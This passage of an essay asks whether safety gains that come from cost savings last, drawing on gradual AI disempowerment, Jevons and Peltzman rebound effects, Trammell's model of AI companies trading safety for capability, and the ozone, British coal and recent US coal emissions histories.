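Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, choose what to buy and demand better treatment, and partly because these systems need people to function. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so governments have a practical reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content.

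If AI systems could do most of this work more cheaply, that reason would weaken. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' earnings, and strikes or mass refusal to cooperate would be much less effective. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen gradually, without any AI system seizing power. They also expect losses in one area to spread to others. For instance, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect people.

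On this argument, much of the decent treatment people receive is a side effect of others needing their work, and AI would make it possible to get that work done without treating people well. Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, since governments that live on oil revenue have less need to tax their citizens, and many give them little say.

Retired people are an obvious counterexample, since many democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care even though they do little paid work. But retired people vote in large numbers, and most workers expect to retire one day. The dispute is therefore about whether votes and laws would still constrain people in power who no longer needed the voters' labour. No society has been in that position, so the argument rests on analogies and reasoning about incentives.

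### Motives fail too

Safety based on conviction would not necessarily last longer, since even Kant's followers accept that good motives can fail. Simmons describes how, on Kant's own account, a person can sincerely adopt a moral principle and then break it through weakness, while condemning themselves for it.

Conviction can also be mistaken. Isserow cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who points out in a reply to Herman that a sense of duty might lead someone to help the art thief if they wrongly believed that helping others mattered more than property rights. She also recalls Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to hand over his friend Jim, a runaway slave, but helps him escape out of compassion. Jim was safer because Huck ignored his conscience, which reflected the norms of a slave-owning society.

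Most companies have mixed motives, which makes their reliability harder to judge. Isserow (2022), in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, discusses a test for people with more than one motive, who pass if duty alone would have been enough to make them act rightly. Herman thought this test too weak, because someone might pass it while their motives agree and still do wrong when another motive conflicts with duty.

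The same problem arises with money. A company that keeps a safer method after the saving disappears may still drop it once it becomes much more expensive than the harmful one, so it matters how much the incentive changed as well as whether the company kept the method.

Some philosophers think duty affects what a person does only when their other motives would lead them to act wrongly. A company's safety principles may work the same way, affecting its decisions only when safety stops being profitable. While safety is profitable, though, a company that would stay safe on principle behaves the same as one that would not, and its own managers may not know which kind it is.

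The only way to find out whether such safety lasts is to see what happens when it stops saving money. Gneezy and Rustichini's study of late pickups at day-care centres had a good design for this kind of question. They counted late pickups before introducing a fine, left some centres without one for comparison, and kept counting after the fine ended. Few governments or companies would agree to test safety incentives this way, so most of the evidence has to come from price shocks, wars and elections.

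## The case that greater use cancels the gain

The offset view is that operators can keep a safer method permanently and still do as much harm as before if they use it more. This can happen with intended safety gains too, but gains that are a side effect of saving money are more vulnerable. Scrubbers, which are installed to reduce pollution, make coal power more expensive and so slightly discourage its use. A method that people adopt to save money is cheaper, so they have a reason to use more of it.

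### Jevons on coal

The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect more efficient engines and furnaces to make Britain's coal last longer, as many people then did. He pointed out that an industry's coal use is the number of works multiplied by the average tons each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable, investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and buyers demand more of it.

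Scottish ironmakers cut their coal use per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and their total coal use then rose tenfold, so their output must have grown more than 30-fold. By contrast, Jevons wrote that Thomas Savery's early steam engine "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". It was so wasteful that hardly anyone ran one.

The Scottish figures don't prove that efficiency caused all of the growth. Britain was also building railways, and its population was rising. A passage that Jevons quotes attributes the iron trade's expansion only "in some part" to cheaper smelting. Jevons made an exception for household fires, which burned about a third of the country's coal. If families could be persuaded to burn less, he thought, most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground.

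Economists now call the extra use a rebound. Most energy rebounds they have measured are partial. A driver with a more efficient car may drive more, but usually not enough to burn all the fuel saved. Rebounds across a whole economy, which were Jevons's main concern, are much harder to measure because energy use also grows for other reasons.

### How much growth cancels a gain

Total harm is harm per use multiplied by the number of uses, so a large enough rise in use can cancel a cut in harm per use. For example, if a safer method cuts harm per use from 10 to 4, total harm returns to its original level when use reaches 2.5 times what it was.

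| Harm per use | Number of uses | Total harm | Share of the gain cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Before the change |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0% |
| 4 | 150 | 600 | 33% |
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 300 | 1,200 | 133% |

If harm per use falls from 10 to 4, use has to grow 2.5-fold to cancel the gain. In general, the break-even growth factor is the old harm per use divided by the new. An 11% rise in use cancels a 10% cut in harm per use, but use has to grow tenfold to cancel a 90% cut. Power companies that switched from coal to gas would have to more than double their output to lose the whole gain, but American generation grew by only 3% in 2025.

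How much use grows depends partly on how far the price falls and how strongly demand responds. Economists measure the response by elasticity, which is roughly the percentage rise in use for each 1% cut in price. If elasticity stays constant, use grows by the old price divided by the new, raised to the power of the elasticity. For use to grow 2.5-fold, elasticity would have to be:

- about 8.7 if the price falls by 10%
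- about 1.3 if the price halves
- exactly 1 if the price falls by 60%.

An elasticity of 8.7 would be extraordinary, so a method that is much safer but only slightly cheaper will rarely lose its whole safety gain through price alone. Jevons's argument suited coal better because coal was both what people were saving and what he worried about, so each saving in coal also lowered costs.

Use can also grow without any change in price if a norm against the harm had limited it. For example, a commander who would refuse to strike a target near homes with an unguided bomb might approve the strike with a guided one. The increase in strikes then depends on how many targets the norm had ruled out, which can't be estimated from a demand curve.

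### Peltzman on car safety

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. But the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers' behaviour had cancelled virtually all of the benefit. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to slow down. Peltzman's data implied that the rules had saved some people inside cars but had led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

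Drivers use some of the improvement to go faster, so harm per mile falls by less than the engineers expected. This differs from Jevons's mechanism because it doesn't require anyone to drive further. Carmakers can likewise use a more efficient engine to sell heavier and faster cars.

Later researchers mostly found much smaller offsets. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, detected some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that belts saved significantly fewer lives than the government's road safety agency assumed, but they did not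 find significant evidence of riskier driving.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated that analysis with data up to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*. They found 5 to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants in states where police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. If belted drivers had become more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died. Most of the estimates show no such rise, although some that give more weight to populous states do.

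In one of Anderson and colleagues' estimates, the fall in deaths grew from 4.5% (not statistically significant) in a law's first year to 8% after four years or more. Early studies might miss the offset if drivers take years to notice that their cars are safer. But if drivers had slowly become more reckless, the fall in deaths should have shrunk over time.

The dispute continues. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that most studies cannot isolate the effect of safety features because they rely on police reports, which leave out the crashes drivers avoided. Comparisons of whole states don't have that problem but can answer fewer questions.

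Peltzman calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" in Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and says that his critics accept the theory and dispute only the size of the response. For seat belts, the evidence since then is against a full offset.

### Trammell's model of risk compensation

Risk compensation, the effect Peltzman described, occurs when people respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously. The economist Philip Trammell writes in *Notes on risk compensation* that the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. His model helps explain why racing drivers might cancel more of a safety gain than commuters do.

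His running example is an AI company, though the mathematics fits anyone who deploys something that could go badly wrong. People outside the company do an amount of safety work, *S*. The company then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The AI either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and the probability that it is safe is

*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*)

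where e is about 2.718. Raising *C* lowers this probability and raising *S* increases it. If the AI is safe, the company gets a benefit of *C* + *k*, and if there is a catastrophe it gets zero. The constant *k* is how much better the company thinks life without the AI would be than the catastrophe. The company chooses *C* to make its expected benefit, *P* × (*C* + *k*), as large as possible.

A little more capability raises the benefit by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*S*. The company keeps raising *C* until the two are equal, which happens at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is no bigger than *k*, it deploys nothing. These are the resulting chances of survival:

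| Safety work, *S* | *k* = −1 | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 37% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 37% | 61% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% | 47% |

When *k* is zero, the company doubles *C* whenever outsiders double *S*, which fully offsets the gain and keeps the chance of survival at 37%. The 37% depends on the formula Trammell chose. Another formula he tries gives 67%, but more safety work doesn't change that figure either.

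The offset is partial only when *k* is negative, meaning that the company considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe. When *k* is positive, which Trammell thinks is the more typical case, safety work lowers the chance of survival. Suppose *k* = 1 and outsiders raise *S* from 2 to 4. If the company left *C* at 1, the chance of survival would rise from 61% to 78%. Instead, the company raises *C* to 3, and the chance falls to 47%.

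Making a technology safer can lead to more accidents if people use it more as a result. Trammell points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, no one would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. In his model, safety work acts like a subsidy for capability. A government that subsidises carrot farming can expect people to eat more carrots, but whether they also eat more potatoes depends on their tastes. Similarly, safety work can be expected to lead people to choose more capability, but whether it also improves their chances of survival depends on their preferences.

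So far we have assumed that the company can always gain by raising *C* further, but real operators reach a ceiling, beyond which a more powerful or more reckless system is no use to them. Suppose the ceiling is 3 and *k* is 1. The company reaches the ceiling when *S* is 4. Doubling *S* to 8 then leaves *C* at 3 and raises survival from 47% to 69%.

Once planes were safe enough for many people to use, further work greatly reduced crashes per flight. This seems to have happened because reckless flying would save passengers only some time and a little money on the ticket. A racing driver, by contrast, can gain a lot from going slightly faster.

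Trammell therefore expects a backfire when life without the system is better than the catastrophe and fear of the catastrophe is keeping use far below its ceiling. He thinks fear often isn't limiting use that much, and that greater use usually cancels only part of the gain. The increase in use also tends to come after a delay, during which the gain is real. The offsetting effect can be worse if people overestimate how much a safety improvement achieved.

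Trammell doesn't claim to know how large the effect is for AI. He suggests that training models on human feedback, which makes them more reliable, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous ones. A reader replied that if companies are already going as fast as they can, safety gains won't make them go faster. Trammell agreed that safety concerns were not holding companies back much when he wrote, but he expected them to matter more as systems became more powerful. He mentions one remedy, a policy that raises safety (*S*) and caps capability (*C*), so that companies cannot respond to the safety gain by adding capability.

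### What competition adds

Trammell considers a company with no rivals, while Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, consider companies that compete to build a risky technology. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains the model in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, provided it avoids disaster. A safety breakthrough makes any level of performance safer, but it also lets companies push performance further to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit.

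The model also has a performance ceiling, beyond which improvement is prohibitively expensive. Companies already at the ceiling cannot turn extra safety into extra performance, so safety improvements always reduce their risk. Companies that care somewhat about safety stop short of the ceiling, and a small safety improvement may only encourage them to move closer to it. Total safety starts to rise once the cost of safety falls far enough for these companies to reach the ceiling. Modeling Cooperation concludes, oddly, that safety research may help most when companies are not safety-conscious.

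The group is more sceptical than Trammell that safety work makes things worse overall. The model can produce that result, but only under restrictive assumptions, including that the improvement works at every level of performance, and the group considers that outcome highly unlikely in practice. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a similar model to study how the price of computing power affects spending on safety. These models show how an offset could arise, but estimating its size would require data on how companies actually respond.

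### Extra use has benefits

The best objection to the offset view is that people use a safer method more because they benefit from it. Even Jevons called the growth that came from burning coal efficiently "gratifying in the present", although he thought it would exhaust the mines sooner.

In the earlier table, 250 uses at a harm of 4 each do as much total harm as 100 uses at a harm of 10 each. But people also get 150 more uses, which account for 600 of the harm. If each extra use is worth 8 to users after costs, the extra uses bring 1,200 of benefit, and society is better off than if use had stayed at 100. If each is worth only 3, they bring 450, and society is worse off. So we can't judge from total harm alone whether the extra use was bad for society.

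The objection is weaker when the harm falls on people other than the user. Users then ignore the harm of 4 and will go ahead with a use worth only 1 to them. On Peltzman's account, drivers reached their destinations faster while pedestrians bore the harm.

The same split can appear in Trammell's model. When *k* is 1, raising *S* from 2 to 4 increases the company's expected benefit from 1.2 to 1.9, even though a catastrophe becomes more likely. For outsiders who gain as much from capability as the company does but value life without AI more highly, with a *k* of 10, the same increase in *S* lowers the expected benefit from 6.7 to 6.1.

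## The case that cheap safety makes binding rules possible

A penalty can stop operators from switching back if the less safe method becomes cheaper again, and a cap can stop extra use from cancelling a safety gain. But governments have to pass these rules first, and the companies affected usually object. On the stepping-stone view, the best time to pass them is when the safer method has just become cheap, because few companies then have much to lose.

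### Who loses from a ban

Suppose ten firms use a harmful method that costs each 100 per unit. The safe method would cost the best-placed firm 95, the next 100, and so on in steps of 5 up to 140. Its cost then falls by 25 for every firm and, some years later, rises by 10.

| Situation | Firms that lose from a ban | Their combined loss per unit |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 180 |
| Safe method 25 cheaper | 3 | 30 |
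| Safe method 10 dearer again | 5 | 75 |

After the price falls, a ban has three opponents instead of eight, and they have a sixth as much to lose. Firms that have already switched may want a ban, since it raises their rivals' costs. The US Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which required automatic couplers on railway cars, after many railways had begun fitting them.

When the cost rises again, two of the firms that had switched would return to the harmful method if a ban didn't stop them. But the higher cost also gives those two firms a reason to campaign for repeal, and more than doubles what opponents would gain from it. The law therefore protects the safety gain only if it is harder to repeal than it was to pass, or if the firms that profit from the law can defend it.

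### Building a coalition

Climate researchers use the term "policy sequencing" for doing this deliberately. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) describes early policies that change circumstances enough for stricter ones to follow. It lists four barriers to strict rules: high costs, groups with a stake in the status quo, weak institutions, and inaction by other countries.

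Germany is one of their main examples. Its solar subsidies made panels cheaper and also created manufacturers and investors who wanted the policy to continue, while the large utilities were reluctant. Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20% to 30%, and then set a target of at least 80% for 2050.

Jonas Meckling and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* in 2015. They found that coalitions for cutting emissions grow stronger as green industries expand, which CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis?* sums up as "carrots buy sticks".

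Pahle and colleagues say their model applies whether the first step was deliberate or accidental, so it can cover side-effect gains. But an accidental first step may produce less reliable allies. Gas producers, for example, gain from rules against coal, but they have no reason to support the next rule if it limits gas.

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon prices across the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. This pattern doesn't establish that the earlier policies made the later ones possible. Pahle and colleagues say a researcher would have to show that a barrier existed, how the earlier policy lowered it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result, which they admit is very hard.

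They also warn of "bad" lock-in, because subsidies are hard to withdraw once companies depend on them. The surcharge that paid for German renewables rose from €35.90 to €52.70 per megawatt-hour between 2012 and 2013. By 2016 the government had exempted more than 2,100 companies from at least part of it.

### CFCs: the rule came before the saving

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

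DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). It stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. In September 1986, a year after British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, DuPont endorsed international limits. It said that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives to bring the alternatives into use.

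The substitutes were expected to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs, so switching offered no saving at first. A rule was still fairly easy to accept. CFCs accounted for only a small part of a refrigerator's price, so refrigerator makers could absorb a large increase in the price of the chemical. For DuPont, CFCs had become a poor business with too much capacity, while the substitutes promised higher margins because few companies could make them. But customers would buy the substitutes only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs.

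The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. Some users then found better methods than the chemical companies were offering. European makers of spray cans switched to hydrocarbons, which turned out cheaper than the recommended substitute, as Falkner found in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). Their progress encouraged European governments to consider tougher limits, and in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Electronics companies had called their CFC solvent essential, but its worldwide use fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992.

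The first rule led to cheaper methods, which made a stricter rule possible. This supports the idea of sequencing, but lawmakers were not securing a safety gain that had already arisen as a side effect. The first rule was possible because the most influential companies expected to lose little from it or to profit.

Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, credit the Montreal Protocol with halting 99% of world production of these chemicals.

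### Cheating in eastern China

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, the type used in foam, since 2010. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about a quarter after 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

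In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

This is unusually good evidence that a rule was preserving a gain. Three decades after the treaty, some manufacturers could still save money by breaking it. They did so when they thought nobody was watching, and largely stopped after they were noticed. The monitoring stations downwind also mattered. Many parts of the world have none, and the researchers could not locate the rest of the increase.

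### British coal: the saving came first

In the 1990s Britain's newly privatised power companies built gas plants because they were cheap and quick to build. Coal's share of electricity fell from about two-thirds to about one-third. Much like the later American gain, this was a side effect of saving money. The share then stopped falling, and in 2012, when coal was cheap relative to gas, it was back to almost 40%.

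From April 2013 the government taxed the carbon in power-station fuel, on top of the European carbon price. By 2015 the tax was £18 per tonne of CO2. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a gas plant roughly 0.4, so the tax added about £16 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power and £7 to the cost of gas power. That raised *w* in the switching rule by about £9 per megawatt-hour. Coal's share dropped to 22% in 2015 and 9% in 2016. Cheaper gas, more wind power and European air-pollution limits that closed several old plants also contributed to the drop.

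In November 2015 ministers proposed closing the remaining coal plants by 2025, unless they captured their carbon. Few people were left to object, and Britain's last deep coal mine shut the following month. The government later brought the deadline forward to October 2024. The last plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed on 30 September 2024.

Cheap gas came first, the tax followed when gas had lost much of its advantage, and the closing date came when coal had few defenders. This is close to what the stepping-stone view predicts. The effect of the closing date is less clear. It gave owners a reason not to pay to extend the life of their plants, but many plants would have closed anyway.

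Gas prices hit records in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Britain paid several coal units to stay on standby that winter, but coal supplied only about 2% of the year's electricity. Germany had also legislated to end coal power, but not until 2038, and it brought plants back from reserve. The main difference was that Britain had already closed most of its plants. In 2018 German researchers had recommended combining closures with a rising carbon price so that the effect on emissions would last, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*.

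### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists objected to drinking, and the bootleggers wanted the bars' customers. Yandle argued that many regulations have this kind of support, and that companies often want rules that protect them from competition.

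The companies that make a law possible can therefore shape it to suit themselves. Small CFC producers, especially in developing countries, were the main losers under the Montreal Protocol because they could not make the complex substitutes. Governments rejected proposals to require the large companies to license their technology.

Refrigerators are a clearer example. In 1992 the campaign group Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer or limit customers' choice of chemical supplier. By 1996 this technology had 90% of the German household market. It did not spread to the United States, where safety regulations effectively kept it out and manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a, which does not harm the ozone layer but is a more potent greenhouse gas than CO2.

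These drawbacks are real, but they did not undo the ozone gain, and companies that profit from a rule have a reason to defend it. The greater risk to durability is that those companies may stop supporting the rule. Yandle notes that companies seek rules that suit the prices they expect. Unexpectedly high energy prices, for instance, made the roundabout routes that regulation required more expensive for American truckers, which added to the demand for deregulation.

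### When a gain relieves the pressure

An early success can also make further rules less likely. American companies began removing CFCs from spray cans in 1975 because customers were worried, and federal agencies later banned most such uses. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, public interest then faded so much that industry hardly needed its lobbying group to prevent further regulation. CFC use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam kept growing, and by the mid-1980s it had more than offset the fall in spray cans.

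The discovery of the ozone hole revived the issue, but advocates of a rule cannot count on a similar discovery. For a cheap substitute to help them, they probably have to act while people still remember the harm.

### The American repeals

Even after a rule passes, a later government can remove it. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which gave it the legal basis to regulate them. It proposed withdrawing this "endangerment finding" in August 2025 and withdrew it in February 2026, along with all its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. The repeal took effect on 20 April. On 14 September the EPA repealed most of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants and proposed repealing the rest.

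States, health groups and others have challenged the vehicle repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. Jones (2026), in *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*, reports that the courts had not settled the disputes over the rollback by 3 November 2026.

Supporters of the stepping-stone view can reply that the power-plant limits were never cheap to meet. Many of the limits relied on carbon capture, and the main deadlines for coal plants were in the 2030s, so owners had not yet made the investments that might have given them a stake in the rules.

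The vehicle standards are a harder case because they had applied since the 2012 model year. Some businesses supported them, including an electric-vehicle trade group that sued to save them, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. But other carmakers urged the court not to bring back the stricter Biden-era version, warning that they might have to restrict sales of petrol and diesel cars (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*).

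A repeal can also be hard to reverse. The EPA argues that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority over these emissions. If the courts agree, a future administration could not regulate them under that law. But repeal may also hurt companies in court. In a Supreme Court case over climate damages claimed by Boulder, Colorado, oil companies argue that regulation belongs to the EPA, not state courts. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, quotes a law professor who thinks the repeal weakens the federal government's argument in support of the companies.

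A rule's form probably also affects how long it lasts. The EPA wrote the repealed standards and could withdraw them without a vote in Congress. Congress wrote the sulphur dioxide permit market into law in 1990, and the CFC limits rest on a treaty. Laws and treaties are harder to undo but also harder to pass, which is why the cost of compliance when legislators vote is so important.

### How to tell whether the rule is doing the work

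Meeting a target is weak evidence that the rule behind it mattered. The EPA's 2015 Clean Power Plan aimed to cut power-plant emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030. The plan never took effect, but emissions had still fallen that far by 2019.

Better evidence would be any of the following:

- **Operators stay with the safer method when it costs more.** They should do so where the rule applies, while similar operators elsewhere switch back.
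- **Harm follows enforcement.** CFC-11 emissions rose while cheating went unnoticed and fell after inspections increased.
- **People pay to avoid the rule.** If permits to pollute trade at a price well above zero, the cap is forcing someone to cut emissions. If they are nearly worthless, it probably isn't.
- **Harm rises after repeal.** This should happen without a change in prices large enough to explain it.

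Where owners have scrapped the old equipment, none of this may be visible until they need to replace what they have now.

The American repeals will test whether the price of alternatives to coal matters more than the rule. The EPA expects coal production for power plants to increase more than tenfold, presumably compared with what the 2024 limits would have allowed rather than with today's output. If coal use instead declines over the next decade about as fast as it would have under those limits, price will have mattered more.

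## Do price advantages reverse? Emissions from power plants and cars

Gas lost much of its cost advantage over coal in the United States in 2021 and again in 2025. Each time, power companies burned more coal and later cut back, even though no new federal limit on carbon from coal plants had taken effect. These episodes are close to a direct test of the self-interest and fragility views, which differ on whether the saving behind a safety gain lasts.

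### How dearer gas brings coal back

Grid operators have to match electricity supply to demand at every moment. They rank the available plants by the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour and use the cheapest first, an order called the merit order. Construction costs don't affect a plant's rank, because that money is already spent. Wind and solar farms come first because they buy no fuel, and nuclear plants usually come next. Coal and gas plants compete to meet most of the remaining demand, and fuel is most of their running cost.

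A coal plant typically needs about 10 million British thermal units (Btu, a measure of heat) to make a megawatt-hour, and an efficient gas plant needs about 7 million. Suppose coal costs $2.50 per million Btu.

| Gas price per million Btu | Fuel cost of gas power per MWh | Fuel cost of coal power per MWh | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $17.50 | $25.00 | Gas |
| $3.50 | $24.50 | $25.00 | Gas, barely |
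| $4.50 | $31.50 | $25.00 | Coal |

Gas can cost about 1.4 times as much as coal per unit of heat before coal plants become cheaper to run. Fuel prices and plant efficiency vary across the country, so a rise in the gas price shifts generation to coal in some places before others. Operators rank plants by running cost every day, so coal output can rise within days or weeks if the coal plants are still standing, staffed and supplied.

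Even a small shift toward or away from coal matters for emissions, because coal produced 19% of the power sector's electricity in 2020 but 54% of its CO2, according to the EIA.

### Two rebounds

Between 2005 and 2025, emissions from American coal plants fell by 61% and those from the whole power sector by 36%, according to EPA data reported in *Coal is booming. Here's what it means for climate pollution* (Storrow, 2026). Coal generation rose in only five of the last 20 years.

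In 2021, the cost of gas delivered to power plants more than doubled, while coal prices stayed fairly stable. Demand for electricity grew by only 3%, but coal generation jumped 17%, according to the research firm Rhodium Group.

In *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025*, Gaffney and King (2026) found that the benchmark gas price rose 58% in 2025 and estimated that power-sector emissions rose 3.8%. EIA later estimated the emissions increase at 4%, or 58 million tonnes.

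| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas price | More than doubled | Up 58% |
| Coal generation | Up 17% | Up 13% |
| Power-sector emissions | Up 7% (103 million tonnes) | Up 4% (58 million tonnes) |
| Share of the fall since 2005 that was undone | About 12% | About 6% |

The last row is a rough calculation. Power plants emitted 1,485 million tonnes in 2025. If that was 36% below the 2005 level, the 2005 level was about 2,320 million. Emissions had dropped to 1,427 million by 2024, a fall of 893 million, and the 2025 rise reversed 58 million of that. The pandemic inflated the 2021 figure by holding down electricity use the year before.

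The 2025 rise in power-sector emissions undid roughly one year of progress at the earlier pace. Between 2005 and 2019, these emissions fell by an average of 56 million tons a year, according to Scientific American.

The 2021 rebound faded even before gas became cheap again. Gas prices rose further in 2022, but power-sector emissions fell slightly, from 1,553 million tonnes to 1,539 million, and in 2023 they fell to 1,422 million, below their 2020 level. EIA's *Annual U.S. coal-fired electricity generation will increase for the first time* (2021) had given reasons to expect that coal's recovery would be limited. Power companies had retired about 30% of their coal capacity since 2010, their coal stocks were low, and mines were slow to raise production.

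The 2025 rebound in coal use is fading too. The United States burned 411 million short tons of coal in 2024 and 451 million in 2025. In November, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast 419 million for 2026, which would reverse four-fifths of the increase. Power plants burned less coal than a year earlier in eight of the first ten months of 2026. EIA forecasts 398 million tons for 2027, below the 2024 level.

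Coal use fell in 2026 even though the power sector was on course to generate 2.7% more electricity than in 2025, a record year. EIA credits new wind and solar farms and a 9% fall in the price power plants paid for gas in the second and third quarters. In September EIA expected the benchmark gas price for the whole year to average only about 3% less than in 2025, so cheaper gas probably explains only part of the fall in coal use. Mild weather in the first three months of 2026 also contributed.

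Some of the coal that American plants no longer burn is going abroad. EIA expects production to fall by only 2% in 2026 and exports to grow by 11%, partly because European and Asian buyers want more coal. The domestic figures therefore overstate the fall in total harm, unless the exports replace coal that foreign buyers would have bought elsewhere.

### How much of the 2025 rise was due to price?

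Electricity demand was also growing, so gas prices can't account for the whole 58 million tonnes. In the appendix to its emissions report, EIA calculates that emissions would have risen by 33 million tonnes if electricity use had grown as it did but each unit had caused as much CO2 as in 2024. The other 25 million tonnes came from a dirtier mix of fuels.

That 25 million is a net figure, because solar and wind made the mix cleaner while coal made it dirtier. Gas generation fell by 64 terawatt-hours in 2025 and gas emissions by 23 million tonnes, or 0.36 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Coal generation rose by 85 terawatt-hours and coal emissions by 78 million tonnes, or 0.92 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If coal replaced all 64 terawatt-hours of gas generation, the switch added about 36 million tonnes.

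So the change in relative prices probably accounts for 25 to 36 million tonnes, equal to 3 to 4% of the decline since 2005. Even that range may include emissions with other causes, such as a gas plant being out of service.

Cold weather is harder to separate out because people with electric heating use more power, while people with gas heating burn more gas, which raises the price that power plants pay for it. Heating degree days, which measure how cold the weather is and for how long, were 9% higher in 2025 than in 2024. Rising exports of liquefied gas also pushed up the gas price. Besides cold weather, EIA lists a hot summer, new data centres and manufacturing as reasons for higher electricity demand.

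Government orders had little to do with it. The Department of Energy ordered five coal plants to stay open past their retirement dates in 2025, but it issued four of those orders at the end of December. Bittle points out in *Data centers are slowing America's shift away from coal* that plants under such orders have been running less than they did before Donald Trump returned to office. The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, the first major one the department kept open, generated less electricity for three quarters in a row than in the same quarters a year earlier. The order kept the plant open, but other power was still cheaper.

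In Texas, demand growth mattered more than price. Solar generation on the state's main grid rose 41% in 2025, but demand grew by nearly 5%, coal generation by 8% and power-plant emissions by 1%. Emily Grubert, who studies climate policy at the University of Notre Dame, told Storrow that cheap wind and solar would not cut emissions meaningfully on their own and that policy would have to do it. Rhodium's Ben King thought it too early to conclude much from one year's data.

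The figures for 2026 support King's view of the short run. Solar farms in Texas are on course to generate 78 terawatt-hours that year, compared with 60 from coal, according to EIA's *Electricity generation from solar could exceed coal in ERCOT*. But Grubert's claim is about whether emissions will fall far enough, and one good year can't settle that question.

### Idle plants, demolished plants and cheaper panels

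Coal's decline came partly from owners running their plants less and partly from owners closing them. The first is much easier to reverse.

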